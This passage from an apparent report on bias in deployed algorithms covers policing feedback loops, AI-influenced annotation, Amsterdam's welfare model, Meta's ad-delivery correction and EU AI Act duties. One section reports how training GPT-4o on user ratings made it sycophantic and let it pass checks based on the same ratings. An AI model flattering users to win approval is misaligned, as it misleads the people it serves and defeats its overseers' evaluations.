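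The method assumes that discoveries reflect the true crime rate in each district. If officers search people more readily in A, each patrol there will find more crime, and the software will treat the excess as a higher crime rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail in such cases. The method also requires some patrols in every district, because weighting can't make up for a lack of records.

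### Evidence from Los Angeles and Baltimore

Tests closer to real policing have had more mixed results than the urn model. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions, where an algorithm chose the areas to patrol on some days and a human analyst chose them on others. The proportions of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two sets of days.

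This is reassuring about the short term, but it is a weak test of the feedback loop. The algorithm learned from burglaries and vehicle crimes, which victims mostly report, rather than from arrests. The trial lasted five to eight months in each division. Because the two methods alternated within the same divisions, a distortion that built up in the crime records could have affected both. Brantingham and Mohler had also worked on the trial's original 2015 study. According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, several of that study's authors had a financial stake in PredPol.

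Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of policing with real crime records from Baltimore. Patrols became more concentrated under both PredPol and the older "hot spots" approach, which maps where crimes have occurred. PredPol produced the smallest average gap in police presence between Black and White neighbourhoods in five of eight scenarios, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period.

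In some scenarios, the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods. A police force therefore cannot assume it knows which group a feedback loop will harm, and should simulate the loop with local data. The simulation should include the method the software would replace, since that method may have its own loop.

### People who learn a system's bias

In the urn model, the bias comes from where officers go, but a system can also change how people judge cases. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these answers, then had 50 new people work with it, giving their own answer to each set before seeing the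 model's.

| Who judged the faces | Share judged "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% |
| AI trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New people, before working with the AI | 49.9% |
| New people, while working with the AI | 56.3% |
| The same people, in the last of six rounds | 61.4% |

The new participants answered each set before seeing the model's response, so they had learned its bias rather than copied its answers. The bias did not grow when people learned from other people's answers. One reason is that participants deferred more to the AI. They changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with it, compared with 11% of disagreements with a person.

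The model exaggerated the bias because the first group's answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot retrained it on correct labels with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias was 3 percentage points. When they used random labels with the same slight bias toward "more sad", it gave that answer every time. If nothing in the pictures predicts the label, the best guess is always the more common answer. More consistent labels should therefore limit how much a model exaggerates a small bias.

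The effect also appeared with a commercial image generator and a social stereotype. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion for photos of financial managers, 85% of the results showed White men. Participants picked a White man as the most likely financial manager 32.4% of the time before seeing these images and 38.2% of the time afterwards. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no significant change.

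In a separate task, participants estimated the direction of moving dots, and an accurate algorithm improved their judgement. They thought it had influenced them more than a biased algorithm had, although the two effects were equally large. People who do not notice an AI's influence are unlikely to correct for it, so asking annotators whether the AI has affected them is a poor check.

### How those judgements return as labels

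Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the model on the new participants' answers, and they don't know how long the learned bias lasts. But a developer could easily create this feedback loop by accident. If the new participants had been annotators, the next model would have been trained on their last-round answers, which had a bias of 11 points, compared with 3 points in the original data.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how strongly AI suggestions affect people's labels. They asked 410 people to tag quotations from community discussions with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some worked alone, and others saw tags suggested by a language model. For the discussions held in New York, majority decisions by people working alone matched 40% of GPT-4's suggestions. When annotators saw the suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending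 on how the screen presented them. Telling annotators that the tags came from an AI did not prevent the increase.

The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show. Annotators working without GPT-4's tags found four quotations in which people based vaccine decisions on data, while those who saw the tags found 19. The task was subjective, so neither figure is necessarily correct, and the experiment did not compare social groups. But it shows that a model's suggestions can influence the labels in a dataset that a developer would describe as human-labelled.

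### Models trained on other models' text

A model's output can also enter training data without anyone reviewing it, for example when developers collect text from the web. Earlier research found that repeated training on generated text makes models lose rare words and unusual cases, a problem called model collapse. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) tested whether such training also increases gender bias.

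The researchers trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. Then they kept the opening of each biography, had the model write the rest, and trained it on the completed biographies. They repeated this for five rounds. After each round, the model read new human-written biographies and chose between two related jobs, such as nurse and physician. The researchers compared how often it chose correctly for men and for women in each profession, and combined the squared gaps into a single score.

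This score rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over the five rounds. The model seemed to get better at predicting text, but the researchers measured this on its training text, which an earlier version of the model had largely written. On a general knowledge test, its accuracy fell from 42% to 32%. The early rounds are more worrying because a developer who checked only general performance would have missed the rise in bias. After the first round, the bias score had already reached 15.8, while the knowledge score had barely changed.

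The result depends on how the model produces the text. When it wrote whole biographies after reading three human examples, the bias score peaked at 18.8 in the second round and was back to 13.5 by the fifth. But the model's accuracy at identifying jobs had dropped from 80% to 72%, so this was not much of an improvement. The experiment used one small model and one dataset, so it cannot show how quickly bias would grow in a large commercial model, whose developers usually filter generated text and mix it with human writing.

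### Training on users' approval

Training a model on users' reactions can make it flatter them, as happened with the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company trains the model by scoring its answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

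OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery. It had also tried the update on a small number of users and judged the results partly by their ratings and preferences. The results looked good, so it released the update. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

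This episode concerned flattery, not unequal treatment of groups, and it provides no evidence that the update made the model less fair to anyone. It does show that ratings measure whether people like an answer, not whether the answer is good for them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* that found the same mismatch: flattering answers increased users' trust in a chatbot but made them less willing to repair conflicts with other people.

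Average ratings could hide unfairness in a similar way. Suppose an update raises approval from 80% to 84% among 95% of users, but lowers it from 80% to 60% among the remaining 5%, who speak a minority dialect. Overall approval rises to 82.8%, so training that rewards approval would favour the update. Breaking the ratings down by group would reveal this problem, but not a bias that users like or fail to notice.

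### Keeping a system's influence out of its data

Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must address feedback loops. One safeguard is random exploration, such as approving some refused loan applicants at random. In Ensign and colleagues' model, patrols sent entirely at random would eventually reveal the true crime rates, but this can take a long time. A police force would need about 3,800 random patrols in each of two districts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 10% and 12%. If it set aside 100 of its 1,000 monthly patrols and split them equally between the districts, that would take more than six years. Random exploration suits systems that make many low-stakes decisions, such as recommending articles, better than those whose mistakes have serious consequences.

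Weighting uses the records an organisation already has. The evidence for it is Ensign and colleagues' proof and simulations, which assume that discoveries reflect true rates. It also becomes unreliable when data are scarce. If a district gets 1% of the patrols, each discovery there counts 100 times, so one lucky find can distort the estimate. A small amount of random exploration helps by guaranteeing every district a minimum number of patrols.

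Experiments directly support using held-out data, which the system has not influenced, to detect the problem. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's tags against human labels on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The model had not changed, so the higher score came from its influence on the labels. Proskurina and colleagues likewise detected the growing gender gap by testing on human-written biographies.

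A developer can therefore have some annotators label a random sample without suggestions, and use those labels only for testing. This may take little extra time, since suggestions did not make annotators faster in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. But these labels only reveal a feedback loop and don't correct it, and they can contain older human biases. They also go out of date, so the developer has to keep collecting new ones.

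Keeping monitoring data separate from training data keeps the check independent. OpenAI used ratings both to train the April update and to decide whether to release it, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to pass. This is a single case, and the company changed several things at once, but the reasoning applies to any measure. If a lender trains a model to equalise approval rates, equal approval rates are no longer independent evidence that the model is fair. The lender should also check another measure, such as how often the model refuses good borrowers in each group.

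The separation between monitoring and training can fail even if nobody puts the monitoring data into the training set. A team that keeps adjusting a model until its monitoring figures look good is, in effect, training on them. To prevent this, someone outside the team can keep test cases that the developers never see, and replace them regularly.

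## Correcting a deployed system and checking the correction

An operator that finds a gap between groups has to decide whether the gap is real, what caused it and what to change. It then has to check the change on new cases, because a correction that works on old records can fail in use.

### From an alarm to a correction

After an alarm, the first step is to measure the gap again on new cases. Alarms go off when a measured gap is unusually large, so part of the gap is often due to chance. Suppose a lender's true gap is 8 percentage points and its alarm goes off above 12. Any alarm then means the measured gap exceeds the true one by more than 4 points. If the lender changes its model and measures 8 points the next month, it may credit the change with an improvement that would have happened anyway. Faulty records can also cause an alarm, for instance after a change in how staff enter people's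 ages. While the lender investigates, staff can recheck every refusal to limit the harm.

To find the cause, the operator can run the old and new versions of its model on both old and recent applicants. In this invented example, a lender's approval gap has grown from 2 to 10 points since it updated its model:

| | Last year's applicants | This month's applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 points | 9 points |
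| New model | 3 points | 10 points |

The old model would have produced almost the same gap this month, so going back to it would barely help. Different people are applying, and the lender needs to find out why. If the gap appears in the final decisions but not in the model's recommendations, the reviewers are causing it.

The operator can then change one or more of four things:

- **The data.** It can collect records from people the system has seen too rarely, or give existing records different weights.
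- **The model.** It can retrain the model with different features or a different target, as the maker of the health-care cost algorithm did.
- **The threshold.** It can move the score at which it acts, for everyone or for particular groups.
- **The use.** It can restrict the system to cases it handles well, turn its decisions into advice, or withdraw it.

The corrected version should first run alongside the current one without deciding any cases. If the results look good, the operator can let it decide a random share of live cases and compare them with the rest. The operator should write down beforehand what result would make it stop, since a team that has spent months on a correction will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

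### Changing the threshold

Changing the threshold requires no retraining, so it is often the only correction available to a customer that buys its model from a vendor. Sometimes one new threshold for everyone is enough. The lender in the earlier example, whose approval rates diverged when it raised its threshold from 600 to 650, could lower it again if it can accept the extra risk.

A more drastic method gives each group its own threshold. Narla tested this with a tool in the free software package Fairlearn, which looks for thresholds that bring the groups' selection rates together. These are the results for 21 combinations of model and dataset:

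| Gap in selection rates before | Combinations | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.2 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Below 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The correction reduced the gap most, proportionally, in a model that predicted which American law students would pass the bar exam, where the gap between White and minority students fell from 0.329 to 0.010. Among models that were already nearly fair, it did worst on one for agricultural loans, where the gap rose from 0.009 to 0.031. Thresholds chosen on past records partly fit chance patterns in those records, and when the true gap is close to zero, they may fit little besides chance.

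However, the evidence for leaving nearly fair models alone is thin. It comes from four combinations and two loan datasets, in which the groups compared were types of business and income bands, not protected groups. One of the three increases, from 0.018 to 0.019, is too small to matter.

The failures among the larger gaps reflect problems with measurement more than problems with the method. Four of the five disappeared when Narla ignored groups of fewer than 30 people. The fifth involved a random forest, which can almost memorise its training records and therefore scores them much more confidently than it scores new people. The gap rose from 0.235 to 0.363 when Narla chose the thresholds on those training records, but fell to 0.007 when he chose them on records not used in training. The count of nine successes out of 14 is slightly generous because it includes the law school data twice. Counting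 them once leaves six out of 11 or seven out of 12.

A correction can also equalise rates by making outcomes worse for every group. One model of consumer loans flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. The correction brought this ratio to 0.97, but the model now predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income band, up from less than 4%, although only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Narla points out that the tool also changed the model's optimisation objective, so the fairness constraint may not be wholly responsible. Even so, a lender that checked only the ratio would not notice that it was about to refuse far more people at every income level.

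All of these tests measured the correction's performance on held-back records from existing datasets, not on live applicants. Amsterdam's experience shows how much this difference can matter.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Smart Check was a model for deciding which welfare applications Amsterdam officials should investigate. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations, to find real problems in a higher share of them, and to have the model show less bias than its caseworkers did. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* draws on code and documents the city released, and on tests it ran for the journalists.

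The model learned from past investigations. It scored each application on 15 features, which did not include sex, nationality or ethnic background, and flagged any score above 0.56. A flag could lead officials to demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee confirmed that the application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

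The city's first version produced these figures:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 53.04% | 34.58% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | Dutch |

Out of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged 530 and was wrong about 177 of them. Out of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, it flagged 346 and was wrong about 137. A non-Dutch applicant was therefore about 29% more likely to face a needless investigation. But the false discovery rate, the share of flagged applicants who were flagged wrongly, was higher for Dutch applicants. An official who looked only at that rate would have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch people.

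The city chose to equalise the false positive share because needless investigations do the most harm, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it saw that rate as measuring the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. This choice is reasonable, but reducing the gap on one measure widened it on the other. If the city had spared 40 of the 177 wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants and changed nothing else, the false positive shares would have been equal, at 13.7%. But the false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would have dropped to about 28%, widening the gap on that measure from 6 points to nearly 12. Lighthouse Reports found that the city's actual correction also widened this gap.

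The caseworkers whom the model was meant to improve on wrongly investigated women more often than men and, it seems, Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Overall, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

### Reweighting the records

To correct the model, the city changed how much each training record counted. Among applications that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. Among applications that had not merited investigation, it did the reverse.

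A standard formula for such weights is:

weight = number of records expected if group and label were unrelated ÷ actual number of records

Suppose 1,000 training records include 400 from non-Western applicants, of whom 240 merited investigation, and 600 from Western applicants, of whom 270 did. Overall, 51% merited investigation. If nationality made no difference, 204 of the 400 non-Western applicants would have (51%), so each of the 240 counts as 204 ÷ 240, or 0.85. (These numbers are invented, and the city may have calculated its weights differently.)

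| | Merited investigation | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Western | 240 records, weight 0.85 | 160 records, weight 1.23 |
| Western | 270 records, weight 1.13 | 330 records, weight 0.89 |

With these weights, 51% of each group merits investigation, so the model is less likely to treat features that correlate with nationality as signs of a bad application.

The reweighting did what the city wanted. The original model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and the new version wrongly flagged both groups at almost the same rate. The city did not try to correct any other bias, and at least one grew. Full-time parents who had done nothing wrong were already more likely than other people to be flagged, and this gap was wider after the reweighting.

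The city had also tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This test was careful by the standards of public bodies. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports it had never checked whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

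### The bias reverses in live use

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened every new application, and its flags led to real investigations (the Algorithm Register dates the pilot from April to July). According to the city's register entry, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

In the pilot, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also failed at its main task, as the city carried out more investigations than before and they were hardly more likely to find a problem. In late November 2023, the city announced that it was abandoning the project.

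Stopping was a sound decision. The city could have adjusted the weights again, but only another live trial would have shown whether the new version worked, and that trial would have harmed anyone it wrongly flagged. The model had not reduced the number of investigations either, so there was little benefit to justify that risk.

### Why the correction may have failed

The surplus of investigations is the easier result to explain. More than half of the training records came from applications that had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants. A model can therefore look accurate on the training records but perform poorly on real applicants. Suppose it flags 60% of the applications that merit investigation and 30% of those that do not. If half of all applications merit investigation, 67% of its flags will be correct, but that share falls to 13% if only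 7% of applications merit it. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low for real applicants and that raising it would have solved this problem.

A higher threshold would not necessarily have removed the reversed bias, which nobody has fully explained. The weights may have overcorrected by compensating for a pattern in past investigations that was weaker among the people who applied in 2023. The labels were also unreliable, and weights could balance them between groups without making them correct. The city admitted that whether an application "merited investigation" was open to interpretation, and past caseworkers may have judged some groups more harshly.

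Chance may account for some of the gap between women and men. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of men and 18.3% of women, a rate 22% higher, the city would need about 2,000 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An operator should calculate the required sample size before a pilot starts and run the pilot long enough to reach it.

The pilot also had no comparison group. Smart Check screened every application, so no caseworkers were screening similar ones at the same time, and nobody can say whether the old process would have treated these applicants any better. The city could have compared the two processes directly by sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers.

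Data protection law kept the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed tests and received only totals for each group. They saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. But the city could not recreate its original division of records into training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its own bias report, though the main findings held up. An operator that wants outsiders to check its work should save the exact data, code and random settings behind every published figure.

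### Meta's continuous correction

Amsterdam corrected its model once and then waited for the results. Meta's Variance Reduction System repeatedly measures who sees a housing advertisement on Facebook and Meta's other platforms, and adjusts the delivery while the advertisement runs.

The system came out of a June 2022 lawsuit in which the US government alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex to determine which users saw housing advertisements. According to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, Meta agreed in the settlement to build the new system, stop using one of its audience-selection tools for housing, and pay a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. Meta (2023) acknowledged that even when advertisers cannot target people by age, sex or postcode, users' interests and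 activity can affect which groups see an advertisement.

The correction starts with the eligible audience, the users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have seen any advertisement on Meta in the past 30 days. For each group, the system calculates two shares:

- eligible ratio = the group's share of all advertisements shown to the eligible audience in the past 30 days
- delivery ratio = the group's share of the times this advertisement has appeared

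It then adds up the differences between the two and halves the total:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

This "variance", which is different from variance in statistics, is the share of views that would have to move between groups to make the ratios match. Suppose the eligible ratios are 15% for Black users, 20% for Hispanic users, 55% for White users and 10% for everyone else, and the delivery ratios are 25%, 15%, 52% and 8%. The differences are 10, 5, 3 and 2 points, so the variance is half their sum, or 10%. Users state their own sex, and Meta estimates race with BISG, the method based on surnames and neighbourhoods.

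When the variance is too high, the system changes how much the advertisement bids for particular users. Each time a user is about to see an advertisement, Meta holds an automatic auction, which the one with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated chance of the desired action + quality score

Suppose an advertisement for a flat has a bid of 10, a 2% chance of a click and a quality score of 0.05. Its total value is 0.25, and it loses to a rival with 0.28. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.2, the value rises to 0.29 and the advertisement wins. The system raises or lowers bids based on the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but it is not given the user's race or sex. Advertisers do not see the adjustments or what they cost.

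### What the official reviewer verified

The settlement required an independent reviewer to check Meta's results every four months. Meta proposed and paid the consulting firm Guidehouse, and the Justice Department approved the choice. The targets are for coverage, the share of housing advertisements whose variance stays within 10% or 5%. The table compares the results in Guidehouse's first report, from June 2023, with those for May to August 2024 in its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). It includes only advertisements that appeared more than 1,000 times.

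| Variance limit | First target | First result | 2024 target | 2024 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target as the targets rose, a better record than most fairness corrections have. But in 2024, about one in seven housing advertisements still had a racial variance above 10%.

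Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly. But Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta had supplied for each advertisement, so it could confirm only that Meta had applied the formula correctly. It could not independently count who had seen the advertisements.

Guidehouse also used artificial data to test how sensitive the results were to Meta's methods. The results depended on how certain Meta had to be of a user's race before counting it. The random noise that Meta adds to protect privacy could also slightly improve the results for advertisements with few views. Some samples of the eligible audience were smaller than planned, and some views were excluded because the user's sex or location was unknown. Guidehouse decided that none of this changed its conclusion, because Meta had beaten the targets by more than the possible error.

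### What outside tests found

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system without Meta's help. They bought the same advertisement twice, once labelled as housing, which switches the correction on, and once without the label. Meta could reject real housing advertisements that lacked the label, so the researchers instead advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each advertisement ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The researchers used North Carolina's voter records, which include race and sex, to build audiences with equal numbers of Black and White men and women.

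The researchers ran 36 such pairs, half to measure differences by race and half by sex. With the correction, racial variance fell from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Differences by sex were smaller even without the correction, with variance below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs.

These figures probably make the system look slightly better than it is. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of the corrected advertisements. This made those audiences bound to look close to the estimate. But advertisements for a hair product and for golf would normally attract very different audiences, so their similarity after correction is still good evidence that the correction works as Meta describes.

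With the correction on, the same budget reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. In four of six pairs for the hair product, both of the groups the researchers compared saw the advertisement less. This is called levelling down, because the gap narrows without either group gaining. Six pairs are too few to say how often this happens. The two versions of each advertisement also ran on separate audiences, so they may have faced different competition.

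The extra cost seems avoidable. Imana and colleagues also split the $20 equally between four campaigns, for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In the vast majority of comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money. Housing advertisers could not do this themselves, because Meta does not let them target people by race or gender, but Meta could do it for them.

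Job and credit advertisements get a weaker version of the correction. Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, announced that Meta had voluntarily extended the system to them in October 2023, with no mention of targets. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product advertisement under each label and compared how much of its audience was Black:

| Label | Black share of the audience |
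|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

This was a single advertisement shown to three audiences, but the correction was consistently stronger where a court could enforce it than where Meta had made it voluntarily.

### Loopholes in the targets

Imana and colleagues also show that a company could meet the targets without giving more people a fair chance to see an advertisement. The targets count how many times an advertisement appears, not how many people see it. If half the eligible audience is female, and the advertisement appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the variance is zero.

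The targets also count every advertisement equally, however often it appears. Meta could meet the 2024 target for race at the 10% limit while leaving 19% of its housing advertisements uncorrected. The researchers estimated the possible effect using almost 33,000 political advertisements, for which Meta publishes budgets and audiences. If the uncorrected 19% were the largest advertisements, they would account for 79% of all views. The researchers have no evidence that Meta left the largest ones uncorrected, but the reviewer's coverage figures would not have revealed it. Separate targets for small and large campaigns would close the loophole.

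Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the system does not account for disability, national origin or combinations of characteristics. She also objects that the baseline depends on past delivery. If women in the eligible audience have been seeing fewer advertisements than men, the system will treat a smaller share for women as correct.

### After the court's oversight

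In January 2023, the Justice Department said that court oversight and regular reviews would continue until 27 June 2026. Meta still had special rules for housing advertisements a month after that date. *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0* (Farah and Jain, 2026) describes changes to Meta's advertising software from 29 July and refers to special categories for housing, employment and financial products.

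The announcement does not mention the Variance Reduction System, so it does not show whether Meta still corrects the delivery of housing advertisements. The question matters more now because Meta's automated audience tool switches on by default when advertisers in these categories set up a new campaign through the software and leave their targeting open. The more Meta's software decides who sees an advertisement, the more a fair audience depends on how Meta corrects the delivery. Researchers can check whether the correction continues without Meta's cooperation by buying pairs of advertisements again, as Imana and colleagues did. If the housing label no longer changes who sees them, the correction has stopped or become much weaker.

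### Repeating a public audit

An outside audit can also test a correction if the auditors repeat it later. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed people's gender from photos. They used 1,270 photos of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

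The companies then released new versions. In *Actionable Auditing*, published in 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photos and added two companies that the first audit had not covered. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
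| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies' overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the smaller gaps did not come from making the software worse for everyone else. Public criticism probably contributed, since Amazon and Kairos, which had escaped it, did worse in the second audit. But the first audit did not test those two companies, so they may also have improved. Both audits used the same photos, so the results may overstate how much the software improved on other faces.

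After reducing errors, two of the companies later withdrew some of their technology. IBM announced in June 2020 that it no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. Microsoft said in June 2022 that it would retire the features that inferred gender, age and emotion from faces, citing the risk of stereotyping and discrimination. Its error rate in classifying the gender of darker-skinned women had been low for years by then, so unequal error rates were no longer the reason for withdrawing that feature.

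## What the law requires and what organisations do

Most organisations that train staff about bias, or monitor a system for it, do so voluntarily. Meta's targets for housing advertisements were binding only on Meta. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for everyone who sells or uses certain systems, but EU lawmakers weakened one of these duties in 2026 and postponed most of the others. American rules are narrower and differ from place to place.

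### Duties under the EU AI Act

The Act separates providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, which use one in their work. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as filtering job applications, deciding university admissions and watching for cheating in exams, as the software in Robin Pocornie's complaint did. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts.

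The current wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. These are the duties closest to bias training and monitoring:

| Article | Duty | Practical start |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Support the AI literacy of staff (any AI system) | February 2025, weaker since July 2026 |
| 14 | Enable human overseers to stay aware of over-reliance (high-risk systems) | December 2027 or August 2028 |
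| 15 | Limit biased feedback in systems that keep learning (high-risk systems) | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 72 | Monitor systems in use (high-risk systems) | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Under the EU AI Act, AI literacy means the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way, including awareness of the harm it can cause. Article 4 requires employers to consider the people on whom they will use the system, but it does not mention unconscious bias or require a course on it. A recruitment firm could probably comply by teaching staff how its software works and whom it might disadvantage.

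Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them, stop them and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since distrusting the AI's advice did little to protect participants in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a list of suspects, the Act also requires two trained people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement.

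Article 15 covers self-reinforcing feedback in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence a system's later inputs. This clearly applies to a recruitment tool that updates itself after every hiring decision. The wording fits less well when a model stays fixed but its outputs shape the data for the next version. Article 10, which requires providers to look for bias in their data, may cover some of those cases.

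Article 72 requires providers to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting, documenting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its life. They must have a written plan and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. But the article does not specify a fairness measure, the groups to compare or a minimum number of cases, so a provider could choose a test that its system is likely to pass. Deployers hold much of the evidence, such as whom an employer finally hired, so providers will need their help.

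A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination could count. The deadline is easier to apply to a sudden failure than to a disparity that shows up only in statistics. If a company needs four months of data to confirm that its system disadvantages a group, it is hard to say on which day it became aware of the incident.

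### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed most duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

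Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The service's October 2026 update reports that they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. Member states were supposed to appoint supervisory authorities by August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that several had not done so when the amendment was published.

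The original Article 4 required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Commission had proposed removing the binding duty on companies altogether, according to its December 2025 slides for member states, *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025). The final law keeps a duty, but an organisation could meet it without checking whether its staff had learned anything.

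The Commission originally had until February 2026 to adopt a binding template for providers' monitoring plans. It must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties take effect. The European Union says the change gives providers more flexibility to suit their own organisations. This flexibility is useful because a medical scanner and a recruitment tool need different checks, but regulators may find it harder to compare the plans of two companies that sell similar systems.

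In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only bought time. But a 16-month delay matters to someone whom an unmonitored system assesses in the meantime.

### When monitoring becomes compulsory

Sources differ on when Article 72 applies. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists it as applying to AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2026. Other summaries give the later dates for high-risk duties as a whole.

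Article 72 formally applies from August 2026, because the amendment postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter and Article 72 is in the ninth. But Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. Until it applies, no system legally counts as high-risk, so providers have nothing to monitor under Article 72.

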